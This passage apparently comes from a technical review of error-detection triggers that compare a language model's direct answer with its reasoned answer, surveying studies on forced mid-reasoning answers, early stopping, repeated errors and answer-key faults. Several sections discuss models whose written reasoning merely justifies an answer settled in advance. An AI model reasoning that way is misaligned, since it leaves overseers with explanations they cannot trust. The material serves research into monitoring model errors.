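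Comparing direct and guided answers gave an F1 of 0.53 on CRAG, barely above the 0.52 from flagging every answer. Asking "are you sure?" did better, with an F1 of 0.66. Flagging an answer when either method flagged it raised F1 to 0.75 and AUROC to 0.81.

That AUROC means recall is 62 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. The combined check also raises every false alarm that the disagreement check does, which is about 7% of correct answers. Its recall must therefore be at least about two-thirds, up from 40% for disagreement alone. GPT-5.1 evidently repeated some wrong answers but reported, when asked, that it wasn't sure of them. Asking takes one short extra request, so an operator who already compares two answers could easily add this question.

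The combination doesn't always help. Adding "are you sure?" lowered the average AUROC from 0.79 to 0.77 for Llama 70B and from 0.75 to 0.71 for Qwen3-8B, because the extra false alarms outweighed the extra errors it caught. For GPT-5.1 on Bamboogle, it lowered F1 from 0.73 to 0.67. Operators should test the combination on their own cases before paying for the additional reviews.

### Which answer to trust after a flag

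When GPT-5.1's direct and assistive answers differ, neither is likely to be right. Madhwal and colleagues report that both were wrong in 67% of these cases, only the assistive answer was right in 15%, and only the direct answer was right in 18%.

The 67% is probably too high as a share of disagreements. The percentages for the individual question sets correspond to about 450 cases, but the published agreement rates imply only about 280 disagreements. For CRAG, the percentages correspond to 62 cases, but the agreement rate implies only about 30 disagreements. The "neither" group seems to include cases where the direct and assistive answers were wrong in the same way, which the comparison would not flag. Without those cases, both answers were wrong in roughly half of the disagreements, and the direct and assistive answers were each correct in almost equal shares of the rest.

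The paper's examples of these cases vary. When asked for the tallest building in the state that contains Yosemite National Park, Gemini 2.5 Pro directly gave the right answer, the Wilshire Grand Center in Los Angeles. When it worked through the plan, it correctly identified California but chose the Salesforce Tower. When asked for the area of the most populous city in Punjab, GPT-5.1 gave 159 square kilometers directly and 1,772 through the plan, neither of which matches the 310 in the answer key.

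The researchers suggest that a correct direct answer may sometimes come from a shortcut, since the model can't reproduce it from the underlying facts. They also suggest that a plan can help a model combine facts it already knows. Both explanations seem plausible, but the counts for GPT-5.1 don't support using either the direct or the guided answer as the default. The reviewer needs to look up the facts, and estimates of review time should include that work.

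### Hidden reasoning in the direct condition

Madhwal and colleagues kept GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort even for its "direct" answers because they could not set its temperature, which controls randomness. Their direct prompt told models not to expose hidden reasoning, which does not prevent the models from reasoning.

They could have used the "none" setting, which rules out reasoning tokens and is the default according to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.1*. At medium effort, the amount of reasoning varies with the question. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) gives an example of a simple request that took only about 50 tokens, and describes the model as more persistent on hard requests. So GPT-5.1 may have answered some of the easy questions almost directly and reasoned at length about the difficult ones, where errors are more common.

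The paper doesn't give a thinking setting for the Gemini models. Google's developer documentation, *Gemini thinking*, lists thinking as on by default for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Developers can turn it off in Flash but not in Pro, according to a reply to Belen_Cebrian in the Google developer forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash problems while trying to deactivate thinking*. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore reasoned before its "direct" answers, and Flash probably did too unless the researchers changed the default.

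The token counts also support this. Direct replies averaged 199 output tokens, although the prompt asked for one line containing only the answer, and a name or date usually takes fewer than 20. The average isn't broken down by model, so we can't tell which models wrote more than they needed to.

This matters for the paper's main claim about scale. The researchers found that plans greatly improved the accuracy of smaller models but hardly helped the commercial ones, and concluded that for the strongest models, plans are mainly useful for detecting errors. But the strongest models were also the ones with hidden reasoning. GPT-5.1 may have gained nothing from a plan because it had already broken the question into steps before giving its direct answer. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the effect of size or better training. Rerunning GPT-5.1 with its effort set to "none"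 would help distinguish the two.

The GPT-5.1 results are still useful for products that always let the model reason, and the 75% flag precision may apply to them more closely than the word "direct" suggests. But the results provide little evidence of how well a truly direct answer would check a reasoned one.

Llama 3.3 70B allows a clearer comparison of direct and guided answers because it has no separate reasoning stage. Its accuracy rose by 5 to 27 percentage points with the assistive plan, depending on the question set. Many of its flagged disagreements would therefore be false alarms in a system that returned the guided answer, as on Bamboogle.

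Even an operator who selects the right setting should check the number of reasoning tokens in each reply. *Reasoning_effort”: “none" is not being respected (gpt 5.1)*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, describes a request for eight replies with reasoning off that returned eight empty ones and used up 800 reasoning tokens. In *Gemini-2.5-flash-preview-09-2025 breaks the thinking_budget parameter*, Joe1 reports that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash used 15,226 thinking tokens with a thinking budget of zero. These are single reports and may reflect temporary faults, but such a fault would turn a direct answer into a reasoned one without any change to the operator's prompt.

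### Who writes the steps

In the main experiments, every plan was correct because people had checked it. This makes the results easier to interpret, since a disagreement can't come from a bad plan. It also means the model had help with the guided answer that it wouldn't have in most products.

Madhwal and colleagues tested whether a model, Qwen2.5-72B, could write the plans instead. They inspected 120 of its plans, 20 from each question set, and judged 103 (86%) valid. They expect weaker models to be less dependable. They did not use these plans in their main experiments, so the effect of invalid plans on error detection is unknown.

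A rough calculation suggests that the effect could be large. Suppose 14% of the plans for GPT-5.1 on CRAG were invalid, and an invalid plan always produced a guided answer different from the direct one. Of the 133 cases where the two answers previously agreed, about 19 would now be flagged, of which about 14 would be correct answers and 5 would be errors. The number of flags would rise from 30 to 49, and flag precision would fall from 77% to about 57%. This is close to a worst case, because a model can sometimes reach the right answer with a faulty plan, and a newer model may write better plans.

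Invalid plans tend to cause visible disagreements. A misread question is a more serious problem, because the model may write a plan that fits its misreading, and the direct and guided answers could then be wrong in the same way. A hand-checked plan prevents this because a person has already worked out what the question requires. For the car-wash question, a good plan would include checking where the car has to be, which nearly reveals the answer. The trigger may therefore catch fewer errors when the model chooses its own steps than it did in this study.

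Some operators could avoid writing a new plan for every case. An insurer with thousands of similar claims could have an expert write one plan for each type of claim, with steps such as checking whether the policy was active on the date of the loss and whether any exclusion applies. The expert would need to check each plan once, and again only if the policy wording changed. Claims that don't fit any of the plans would still need a new plan or go straight to a reviewer.

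## Experiments that read the model's answer during its reasoning

Comparing a direct answer with a reasoned one shows whether the answer changed, but not when. To find out when, researchers cut a chain of thought at successive points and make the model answer at each cut. The answer at the first cut, before any reasoning, is a direct answer, and the answer at the last cut, after all the reasoning, normally matches the reasoned answer.

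Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed the method in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to test whether written reasoning reflects how a model reaches its answers. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its reasoning averaged four sentences. They cut it off after each sentence and asked the model for the most likely option.

Reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, and more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. The disagreement trigger would send the same shares of cases to human review.

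Reasoning can change many answers without improving accuracy much. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%. Yet cutting the reasoning short changed the answer more often on LogiQA than on any other question set except AQuA. Changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong must have nearly canceled out, so when the direct and reasoned answers to these questions differ, the reasoned one is barely more likely to be right.

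### How early the answer settles

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the method to recent open models that write much longer reasoning. They closed the reasoning block after each sentence and recorded the answer. The table shows how often the answer changed at least once.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
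|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 2% | 1% | 13% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 41% | 32% | 44% |
| Writing a search query | 47% | 40% | 25% |
| Math with a numeric answer | 81% | 69% | 90% |

The trigger compares only the first and last answers, so it would defer at most these shares of cases, and fewer if some answers changed and then changed back. For Qwen3-4B, the paper gives an overall figure of 32%, which appears to exclude brief changes of answer and does not show the large differences between tasks.

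Qwen3-4B changed its answer an average of about seven times per math problem, but fewer than two of those changes lasted for several sentences. After the last change, the model wrote about 850 more tokens on average, or 43% of its reasoning.

The results for choosing a tool are unfavorable to the trigger, which would flag at most 2.3% of Qwen3-4B's cases. If the model picked the wrong tool in 10% of cases, the trigger could catch no more than 23% of those errors.

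When the reasoning only justifies an answer the model has already chosen, agreement between the direct and reasoned answers adds little evidence that the answer is right. Suppose the direct answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are wrong 20% of the time. If the reasoning is always a fresh attempt with the same error rate and independent errors, about 6% of the agreed answers will be wrong. If the reasoning justifies the direct answer in 60% of cases and is a fresh attempt in the rest, that rises to about 16%. If it always justifies the direct answer, 20% of the agreed answers will be wrong, the same as with no check.

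An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was only a justification. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) suggests that larger models may already have the knowledge that the reasoning spells out in their weights. Such a model could reach the same correct answer with or without writing the steps.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Theater* that how early a model settles on an answer depends on the kind of question. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B with probes, small classifiers trained to read an answer from a model's internal activity. On easy recall questions, the probes could read the final answer long before it appeared in the written reasoning. On hard science questions that required several steps, the models seemed to work the answer out as they went. Agreement between the direct and reasoned answers should therefore be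 stronger evidence that the answer is right on the hard questions, since a model that recalls a false fact at the start may simply justify it in its later reasoning.

An answer that a probe can read during reasoning may just be the one the model is about to mention, rather than its final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested Qwen3.5-4B on artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 97% of the time but the final answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. In another test, with Qwen3-8B and exam questions, the final answer was easier to read than the candidate about to be mentioned.

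### Stopping when forced answers agree

If a model's answers settle early, software could save computation by making the model answer at regular intervals and stopping it once enough recent answers match. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested 3,520 versions of this rule, which differed mainly in how many recent answers they compared, from 1 to 30, and what share had to match. They generated complete reasoning traces from two models on three sets of math problems, then worked out where each version would have stopped the reasoning.

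No rule met any of the three standards the researchers set before looking at the held-out data. Each standard limited the loss in accuracy and required a minimum saving in tokens. Savings also had to be positive in at least 70% or 80% of the 18 combinations of model, problem set and random seed.

| Gate | Accuracy loss allowed | Saving required | Smallest loss at that saving, agreement rules | Result for DEER |
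|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.0 point | 10% | 2.7 points | 0.3 points lost, 28% saved |
| Balanced | 2.0 points | 20% | 6.2 points | 1.0 point lost, 30% saved |
| Token-efficient | 3.5 points | 30% | 11.8 points | 2.8 points lost, 32% saved |

DEER, a rival method, passed all three. It prompts the model for a trial answer at natural breaks in the reasoning and ends the reasoning if the model gives that answer a high enough probability. Stopping early was therefore possible on these problems, but agreement alone was a poor sign of when to stop.

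On the training data, 478 of the agreement rules had passed a gate. An operator who tries many versions of a trigger on one sample could easily be misled in the same way, and should test the chosen version on new cases.

The rules failed because early agreement was often temporary. In one of 1,500 traces from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the model gave 37 as its forced answer ten times in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46. In nearly half of the traces, the model gave three matching answers that it later abandoned, and 84% of those traces ended with the right answer. Across all 18 combinations, the first agreed answer was right 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the answer after completed reasoning.

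If an operator sent a case to review whenever the first agreed answer differed from the final one, at most about 20% of the flagged cases would have a wrong final answer, because 14.8% of the final answers and 72.5% of the early ones were wrong. At the prices given earlier, review would only break even at that rate.

Requiring more matching answers in a row reduced the share of stops where the model would later have abandoned the agreed answer, but it also saved fewer tokens. With 12 in a row, that share was 10.6% and the rule saved 32% of the tokens. With 24, the share was 7% and the saving was 13%. Requiring 30 brought no further improvement.

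Forced answers from one trace share most of their text, and they also depend on how the request for an answer is worded. Mo and colleagues cut the traces at the same places and used two differently worded requests. The two requests produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning, but only 16% of the time in the final third. Two people examined 134 wrong answers on which the rule had stopped and judged that the model had settled on the answer in only a quarter of the cases. Most of the rest were provisional answers that the model gave because it was forced to answer.

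Agreement over a whole trace was more informative than agreement near its end. In the DeepSeek traces, accuracy was 97.8% when all the forced answers agreed and 90.4% when the last five agreed, which is about the same as for completed traces in general. This is mildly encouraging for the disagreement trigger, which includes an answer from before the reasoning starts.

*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) gives another reason to take the direct answer before any reasoning begins. It tracked how models scored the answer options on image questions that they eventually got wrong. Before any reasoning, the correct option was slightly ahead. By a quarter of the way through the reasoning, a wrong option had overtaken it, and that option stayed ahead to the end. Comparing the final answer with one forced at the quarter mark would therefore have missed an error that a comparison with the starting answer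 would have flagged.

### Correct answers lost to further reasoning

Reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) names the main paths an answer can take. The paper defines these paths by letting the model finish its reasoning many times from each point, but the names also work for forced answers. The last column assumes that the system returns the reasoned answer.

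| Path | Direct answer | Partway through | Reasoned answer | Effect of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable success | Right | Right | Right | No review |
| Detour success | Right | Wrong at some point | Right | No review |
| Rescue | Wrong | Either | Right | False alarm |
| Escape | Right | Either | Wrong | Catches the error |
| Failed rescue | Wrong | Right at some point | Wrong | Catches it only if the two answers differ |
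| Never discovered | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Catches it only if the two answers differ |

The value of a flag depends largely on how many rescues there are compared with escapes. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (November 2026), Zhou, Rong and Lin measured how often a model loses a correct answer. They forced a small DeepSeek model to give an answer every 512 tokens while it worked on math problems. In 379 traces, the model gave a correct answer within the first 2,048 tokens. They then let it continue four times from the first correct answer in each of these traces.

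In 348 of the 379 cases, all four continuations kept the correct answer. In 13 cases (3.4%), at least two lost it. On average, continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The losses were concentrated in a few problems. Across eight runs of each of 367 problems, ten problems accounted for 40% of the traces that went from right to wrong.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon et al., 2026) reports much higher rates. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Qwen3 gave a correct forced answer at some point and then a wrong final answer in 22% of cases. On AIME 2025, a competition with only 30 problems, the rate was 33%. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly counted six missing bricks in a picture, then changed its answer to five after misreading one side.

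Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from what they count. Caldarella and colleagues forced an answer after every line of reasoning, about 125 times per GPQA question, and one correct answer anywhere was enough for a question to count. A model that keeps switching among four options will often land on the right one by luck. Caldarella and colleagues argue against this explanation because the problem was more common on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where lucky guesses are easier. But their count includes correct answers that appeared only briefly. Harder questions don't seem to explain the gap, since Zhou and colleagues found a rate of 3.8% on olympiad problems, where about half of the final answers were wrong.

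That result also limits how much a reviewer can gain by going back to an earlier answer. On the olympiad problems, only about 7% of the traces that ended in a wrong answer contained a correct one earlier.

Mo and colleagues' data show most clearly which answer is more often right when the two disagree. With 12 matching answers required before stopping, the model was stopped 216 times at an answer that differed from the one it would have finally given. The final answer was right in 155 of these cases (72%), the earlier one in 16 (7%), and neither in 45 (21%). If the system had returned the final answer and flagged all 216 cases, that answer would have been wrong in 28% of them.

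A reviewer should therefore usually start from the reasoned answer, at least on math problems like these. The balance between the direct and reasoned answers will be different on tasks where reasoning helps less, such as LogiQA. Flagged reasoned answers still need review, because more than a quarter of them were wrong.

### When a forced answer understates what the model can do

A forced answer can be wrong even when the model would probably reach the right one if it kept reasoning. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut reasoning traces after the first 10% and compared two ways of continuing them. In one, they added "Therefore, the final answer is" and allowed the model at most 64 more tokens. In the other, they let the model continue reasoning freely, eight times per trace.

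For Qwen3-32B on MATH500, at least six of the eight free continuations were right for 70% of the problems, but the forced answer was right for only 34%. The paper says forcing failed in 42% of the cases where free continuation worked. That figure looks too low, because forcing would have failed in at least half of those cases even if all its correct answers were among them. The researchers count 208 such failures, which is 42% of all 500 problems but about 59% of the 350 that free continuation could solve.

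Two of their examples show forcing producing a wrong answer. The sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100 equals −50, and all eight free continuations reached this answer, but the forced answer was 50. The other problem starts from 1, applies the function 2ˣ four times, and takes the square root of the result. The correct answer is 256, but the forced answer was 4, the value after only two applications.

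A trigger based on these forced answers would produce mostly false alarms. GPT-OSS-120B solved 96% of the MATH500 problems when it finished its reasoning, but only 22% of the answers it was forced to give after 10% of its reasoning were right. At least 74 of every 100 problems would therefore be reviewed needlessly, and at most about 5% of flags would catch a wrong final answer. The gap between free and forced answers had almost disappeared for Qwen3-32B once it had written 70% of its reasoning, but a forced answer that late is also much less independent of the final one.

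Zhou and colleagues deliberately produced the same kind of false alarm. At 90 points where the model had a correct answer, they inserted a sentence into its reasoning that said there was an error and gave a wrong answer instead. The model was correct only 32% of the time when forced to answer right after this sentence, but 94% of the time when it continued reasoning, almost the same as without the sentence.

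### Forced answers and ordinary direct answers

A forced answer partway through the reasoning is a poor substitute for a normal direct answer. With thinking switched off, Qwen3-32B solved 91% of the same MATH500 problems, compared with 34% for answers forced 10% of the way through the reasoning. The thinking-off replies averaged about 700 tokens, which gave the model room to work through the steps, while the forced answers left it almost none.

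Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning can produce less accurate answers than having it answer without reasoning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tracked forced answers on arithmetic problems that the original model had solved correctly. Many forced answers were right before any reasoning, but accuracy fell sharply after the first few steps and recovered only near the end. The paper suggests that unfinished work draws the model toward intermediate results, such as the value of one column, without erasing its information about the final answer. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) similarly found that, before forced answers became reliable, a model's internal activity could help predict whether its final answer would be right.

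Forced answers can contain leaked reasoning, as can the replies of hybrid models with thinking turned off. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found signs of this when they compared ten stopping methods in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*. They also cut traces at random points and found that answers switched between right and wrong more often than expected from random sampling alone.

Only the forced answer taken before any reasoning is close to the direct answer that the trigger compares with the reasoned one. Even that is a strict version, because Datta and colleagues recorded a single token for most math answers, which gave the model no chance to calculate in writing. This probably explains part of the 81% change rate for Qwen3-4B. The later forced answers can still show whether a reasoned answer was there from the start or emerged only at the end.

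### Rerunning the end of the reasoning

The operator can also let the model write a new ending from the cut instead of forcing an answer there. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) kept the first three-quarters of each trace and had the model regenerate the rest. They defined prefix consistency as the rate at which the original answer reappears, and used it to weight votes among many reasoned answers. An operator could also send a case to human review when the new ending leads to a different answer.

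Correct answers reappeared more often than wrong ones for all five models and all four sets of science and math problems. These are the results for GPT-OSS-120B, restated as measures of a review trigger.

| Problems | Correct answers that reappeared | Wrong answers that reappeared | Flag recall | False-alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science olympiad | 66% | 22% | 78% | 34% | 0.72 |
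| HMMT 2026 (math) | 88% | 48% | 52% | 12% | 0.70 |
| AIME 2025 (math) | 96% | 62% | 38% | 5% | 0.67 |
| Brumo 2025 (math) | 84% | 57% | 43% | 16% | 0.64 |

On AIME, a flag would rarely interrupt a correct answer, but it would miss more than 60% of the wrong ones because the rerun would repeat them. The true recall is probably even lower, because Iwase and colleagues averaged only over problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. This excludes the problems it always fails, where the same mistake is most likely to recur.

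The rerun uses about a quarter as many tokens as the original trace, and it avoids the distortion of a forced answer because the model finishes its reasoning normally. However, any mistake in the first three-quarters of the original text carries over into the rerun. A direct answer from a separate request is generated without that text, so it has a better chance of revealing an early mistake, while the rerun is better suited to catching mistakes near the end.

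## Experiments on errors that repeat across answers

The disagreement trigger misses an error when the model gives the same wrong answer directly and after reasoning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* measured the collision rate, or how often wrong answers match, with a model's reasoning on and off. It found that wrong answers match more often when the model reasons.

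### How reasoning concentrates errors

In the study, Althoubi ran the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 in both direct and reasoning modes on 1,171 problems. The problems came from MATH500, the competition sets AIME and AMC, GPQA-Diamond (198 science questions with four options) and MMLU-Pro (300 exam questions with ten options). Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode. Four more models, two that always reason and two with no reasoning mode, brought the total to 74,944 answers.

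For each problem with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the chance that two of them picked at random would match. If a model gave *n* wrong answers to a problem, and gave one particular wrong answer *k* times, then

collision rate = (sum of *k*(*k* − 1) over the different wrong answers) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

Suppose the right answer is 10, and the model answers 10 three times, 12 three times, 15 once and 20 once. It has five wrong answers, so the collision rate is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4), or 0.3. If four of the five had been 12, the rate would be (4 × 3)/(5 × 4), or 0.6.

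Reasoning raised the average collision rate for both model sizes on all five problem sets. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter model. A problem is "at risk" if fewer than half of the model's answers to it were right.

| Problems | Collision rate, reasoning off | Collision rate, reasoning on | At risk, reasoning off | At risk, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.297 | 0.487 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
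| AIME | 0.096 | 0.193 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC | 0.163 | 0.594 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.609 | 0.744 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.590 | 0.771 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

The ten differences come from two sizes of one model, so they aren't independent tests, and four of them could be chance if taken alone. But all ten were in the same direction. On MATH500, each of the four reasoning models or modes also had a higher collision rate than each of the four without reasoning.

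Models solve many of the easier problems when they reason, so their remaining errors are on harder ones, where wrong answers might be more alike anyway. To control for this, Althoubi repeated the comparison on only the problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. Reasoning still raised the collision rate in all nine comparisons that had enough problems. For the larger model on MATH500, it rose from 0.297 to 0.453 across 19 problems.

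The paper also counts the different answers each mode gave on MATH500. The larger model gave 334 with reasoning and 542 without. This is weaker evidence because the model made about 160 errors with reasoning and about 560 without, and fewer errors naturally produce fewer different answers.

Reasoning may concentrate errors, as model size seems to, because most of the errors it removes are careless slips. It also leaves far fewer errors overall. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of problems at risk fell from 37% to 14%.

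The balance between these two effects depends on the type of question. Multiplying the share of problems at risk by the collision rate gives a rough index of how often two answers in the same mode would share an error. For the larger model, reasoning lowers this index by 58% on MATH500, but by only 14% on GPQA-Diamond and 20% on MMLU-Pro. On those two multiple-choice sets, the share of problems at risk falls about twice as much as the index.

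### Matches between a direct and a reasoned error

Althoubi compared reasoned answers with other reasoned answers, and direct answers with other direct answers. The trigger compares a reasoned answer with a direct one. If a model's wrong reasoned answers were always 12 and its wrong direct answers were always 15, both of Althoubi's collision rates would be 1, yet the trigger would catch every error.

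The same data could supply the missing figure. Eight reasoned and eight direct answers to a problem make 64 pairs with one answer of each type. Across all problems, an analyst would count the pairs in which both answers are wrong and the pairs in which both give the same wrong answer. Dividing the second count by the first gives the collision rate that matters for the trigger. Dividing the second count by the total number of pairs gives the share of cases in which an error would escape review.

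For example, suppose the wrong reasoned answers to one problem are 12 (four times) and 15 (once), and the wrong direct answers are 12 (twice), 15 (once) and 18 (three times). Of the 5 × 6 = 30 pairs in which both answers are wrong, 4 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 9 match, so the collision rate is 30%. The trigger would miss an error in 9 of all 64 pairs, or 14%.

Doing this would not require running a model again, because Althoubi's released records include the answer in every reply and an identifier for every problem. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) released similar counts for GPT-4.1 mini with and without a prompt to reason step by step. GPT-4.1 mini is an OpenAI model without a separate reasoning stage.

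The published rates already set a ceiling. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, if every problem counts equally, the average chance that a direct error matches a reasoned one can't exceed

√(collision rate with reasoning × collision rate without).

For the larger Qwen3 model, on the MATH500 problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, the ceiling is √(0.453 × 0.297), or 0.37, while two reasoned errors matched at a rate of 0.45. On GPQA-Diamond, the ceiling is 0.70, compared with 0.75 for two reasoned errors. So when both answers are wrong, a direct answer should be less likely than a second reasoned answer to repeat the first reasoned answer's mistake.

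This supports Wu and colleagues' argument for using a direct answer as the check, but on multiple-choice questions the ceiling is still high enough for most joint errors to go unflagged. These "direct" answers also contained a lot of written work. With thinking off, the larger model wrote almost 900 tokens per MATH500 problem and more than 3,000 per AIME problem, so a prompt that allows only the final answer might give a different result.

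### Errors that survive repeated sampling

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats every time. They call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely reply is wrong and 15 further random samples all give the same wrong answer. They tested nine models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia questions and on science questions from a set called SciQ. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

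They then tested several ways of detecting errors on two sets of cases. One contained only self-consistent errors and the other only varying errors, with equal numbers of each. These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

| Signal | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (how widely ten samples spread over different meanings) | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability the model gives its own reply | 0.82 | 0.63 |
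| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The result for semantic entropy largely follows from the definition of self-consistent errors, since a measure of variation can't detect errors chosen because they don't vary. The score is below 0.5 because correct answers vary slightly more than these errors do. The other rows are better evidence that self-consistent errors are hard to detect, because their signals don't depend on repeated samples.

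Tan and colleagues sampled all their answers the same way, without switching between direct and reasoned answers, so the trigger may catch some self-consistent errors. In Jo's car-wash test, for example, asking for the direct answer again would not have revealed the error, but comparing it with the reasoned answer usually would have. It is not known how many self-consistent errors can be caught this way.

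Ding found that high agreement can be a poor indicator of accuracy. In that study, 53 people on a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers, 50 for each question they were assigned. In 77% of the GPQA-Diamond cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers matched. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement cases, compared with 52% of all cases. If only the low-agreement cases were flagged for review, about 65% of the flagged cases would be wrong, but reviewers would find fewer than a third of all errors.

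Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step lowered the error rate among its high-agreement answers from 39% with a plain prompt to 28%. Agreement can therefore become more trustworthy because the model makes fewer errors, even if the remaining errors are more alike.

The participants wrote their own prompts, and rewording a question often didn't expose the error. On 28% of the GPQA-Diamond questions, GPT-4.1 gave a consistently wrong answer to every participant who had that question, usually two or three people. The participants did not record which version of the model they used, so Ding reran 48 questions with fixed versions. GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini's, although both models got 48% right.

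### Why a model repeats the same mistake

A model may repeat an error because it learned something false, or because it always fills a gap in its knowledge the same way. Tan and colleagues did not test causes, but one of their results points to this explanation. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. If most of these errors came from confusing questions or faulty answer keys, Llama would probably have made more of them too. Reasoning can't reliably supply a missing fact, which may be why GPT-5.1 repeated so many of its errors on CRAG. Giving the model a reliable document is more likely to help.

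A model can misread a question even when it has all the facts it needs. Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, try to detect this from the chain of thought. They show a model only the reasoning and ask it to reconstruct the question that the reasoning answers. They then compare the reconstruction with the original question in three ways: a similarity score, the model's own judgment, and a separate model's check of whether the original supports the reconstruction. If at least two indicate a mismatch, the system declines to answer.

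In the car-wash case, if the reasoning covered only the short distance, the question reconstructed from it might be "Should I walk or drive 50 meters?" The missing car wash would reveal the mistake even if the direct and reasoned answers were both "walk".

Gourabathina and colleagues tested four models on nine sets of questions, some of which included questions with no answer. Their method chose correctly between answering and declining more often than five rival methods in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set. For GPT-OSS-120B, it chose correctly 76% of the time on average, compared with 65% for the best rival. The rivals did not include the disagreement trigger, and the researchers did not check whether direct answers contained the same misreadings. The method could miss a misreading if the model copies the question correctly at the start of its reasoning but misreads it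 later.

A model's direct and reasoned answers can also rely on the same bad source. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, thinking did not stop models from trusting impossible statistics. The models read a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. In some versions, an analyst estimated customer retention at 75% from 2,400 accounts, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. A sample that size should give an interval of roughly 73% to 77%. The researchers measured how far each model moved from the other sources' estimates toward the analyst's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

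For each of the four hybrid models, the effects of impossible and valid statistics differed by at most 0.03, whether thinking was on or off, although the difference was 0.08 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a separate set of trials. The analyst's overall influence sometimes differed between the two modes, so the trigger might still flag some of these cases, but not because either mode had detected the impossible statistics.

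Asking the model to check the source separately is of limited use. When the models saw only the analyst's claim and had to review it, they nearly always spotted the impossible retention interval, but they also criticized every valid claim. An operator who treated any criticism as a warning would send every case to review. A short program that recalculates the interval from the sample size would work better for this kind of fault.

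A limited choice of answers also makes shared errors more likely, but the number of options matters less than it would if wrong choices were random. In that case, two errors would match a third of the time with four options and a ninth of the time with ten. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, they matched 77% of the time on GPQA-Diamond and 75% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 26% on AIME, where the model has to produce a number. Adding weak options to a question therefore probably won't reduce shared errors much if one wrong option is tempting.

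Some of this agreement comes from the position of the options. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA-Diamond questions, and GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer in every order for only 35% of them. It chose the last option about 16% of the time instead of the expected 25%. An operator could order the options differently in the direct and reasoned requests. Answers that depend on position would then be more likely to change and trigger a review, although some correct answers would change too.

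Shuffling also lowered the model's accuracy from 50% to 29%. A preference for certain positions can't easily explain this drop on its own, because the correct answers were spread evenly over the four positions in the original order. Chance, memorized questions or a scoring fault might account for it.

Finally, the answer key may be wrong. Ding describes a question where the key lists B but GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all answer D. Ding's sample may contain more such errors. Claude Opus 4.7 got only 58% of 48 GPQA-Diamond questions right, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B got 69% of the full set right in Althoubi's test.

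Mistakes in the answer key inflate the count of shared errors. If the key is wrong on 2% of questions and 1% of the agreed answers are actually wrong, the measured error rate will be about 3%. Someone should therefore recheck the key for every apparent shared error before counting it as one the trigger missed.

### Asking a different model

If the false belief or habit belongs to one model, another model may not share it. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different companies. The paper scored each pair of answers from 0 to 1 for similarity in meaning. The usual self-consistency signal is one minus the average similarity among a model's own answers. The paper's alternative is one minus the average similarity between the model's answers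 and those of the whole group of models.

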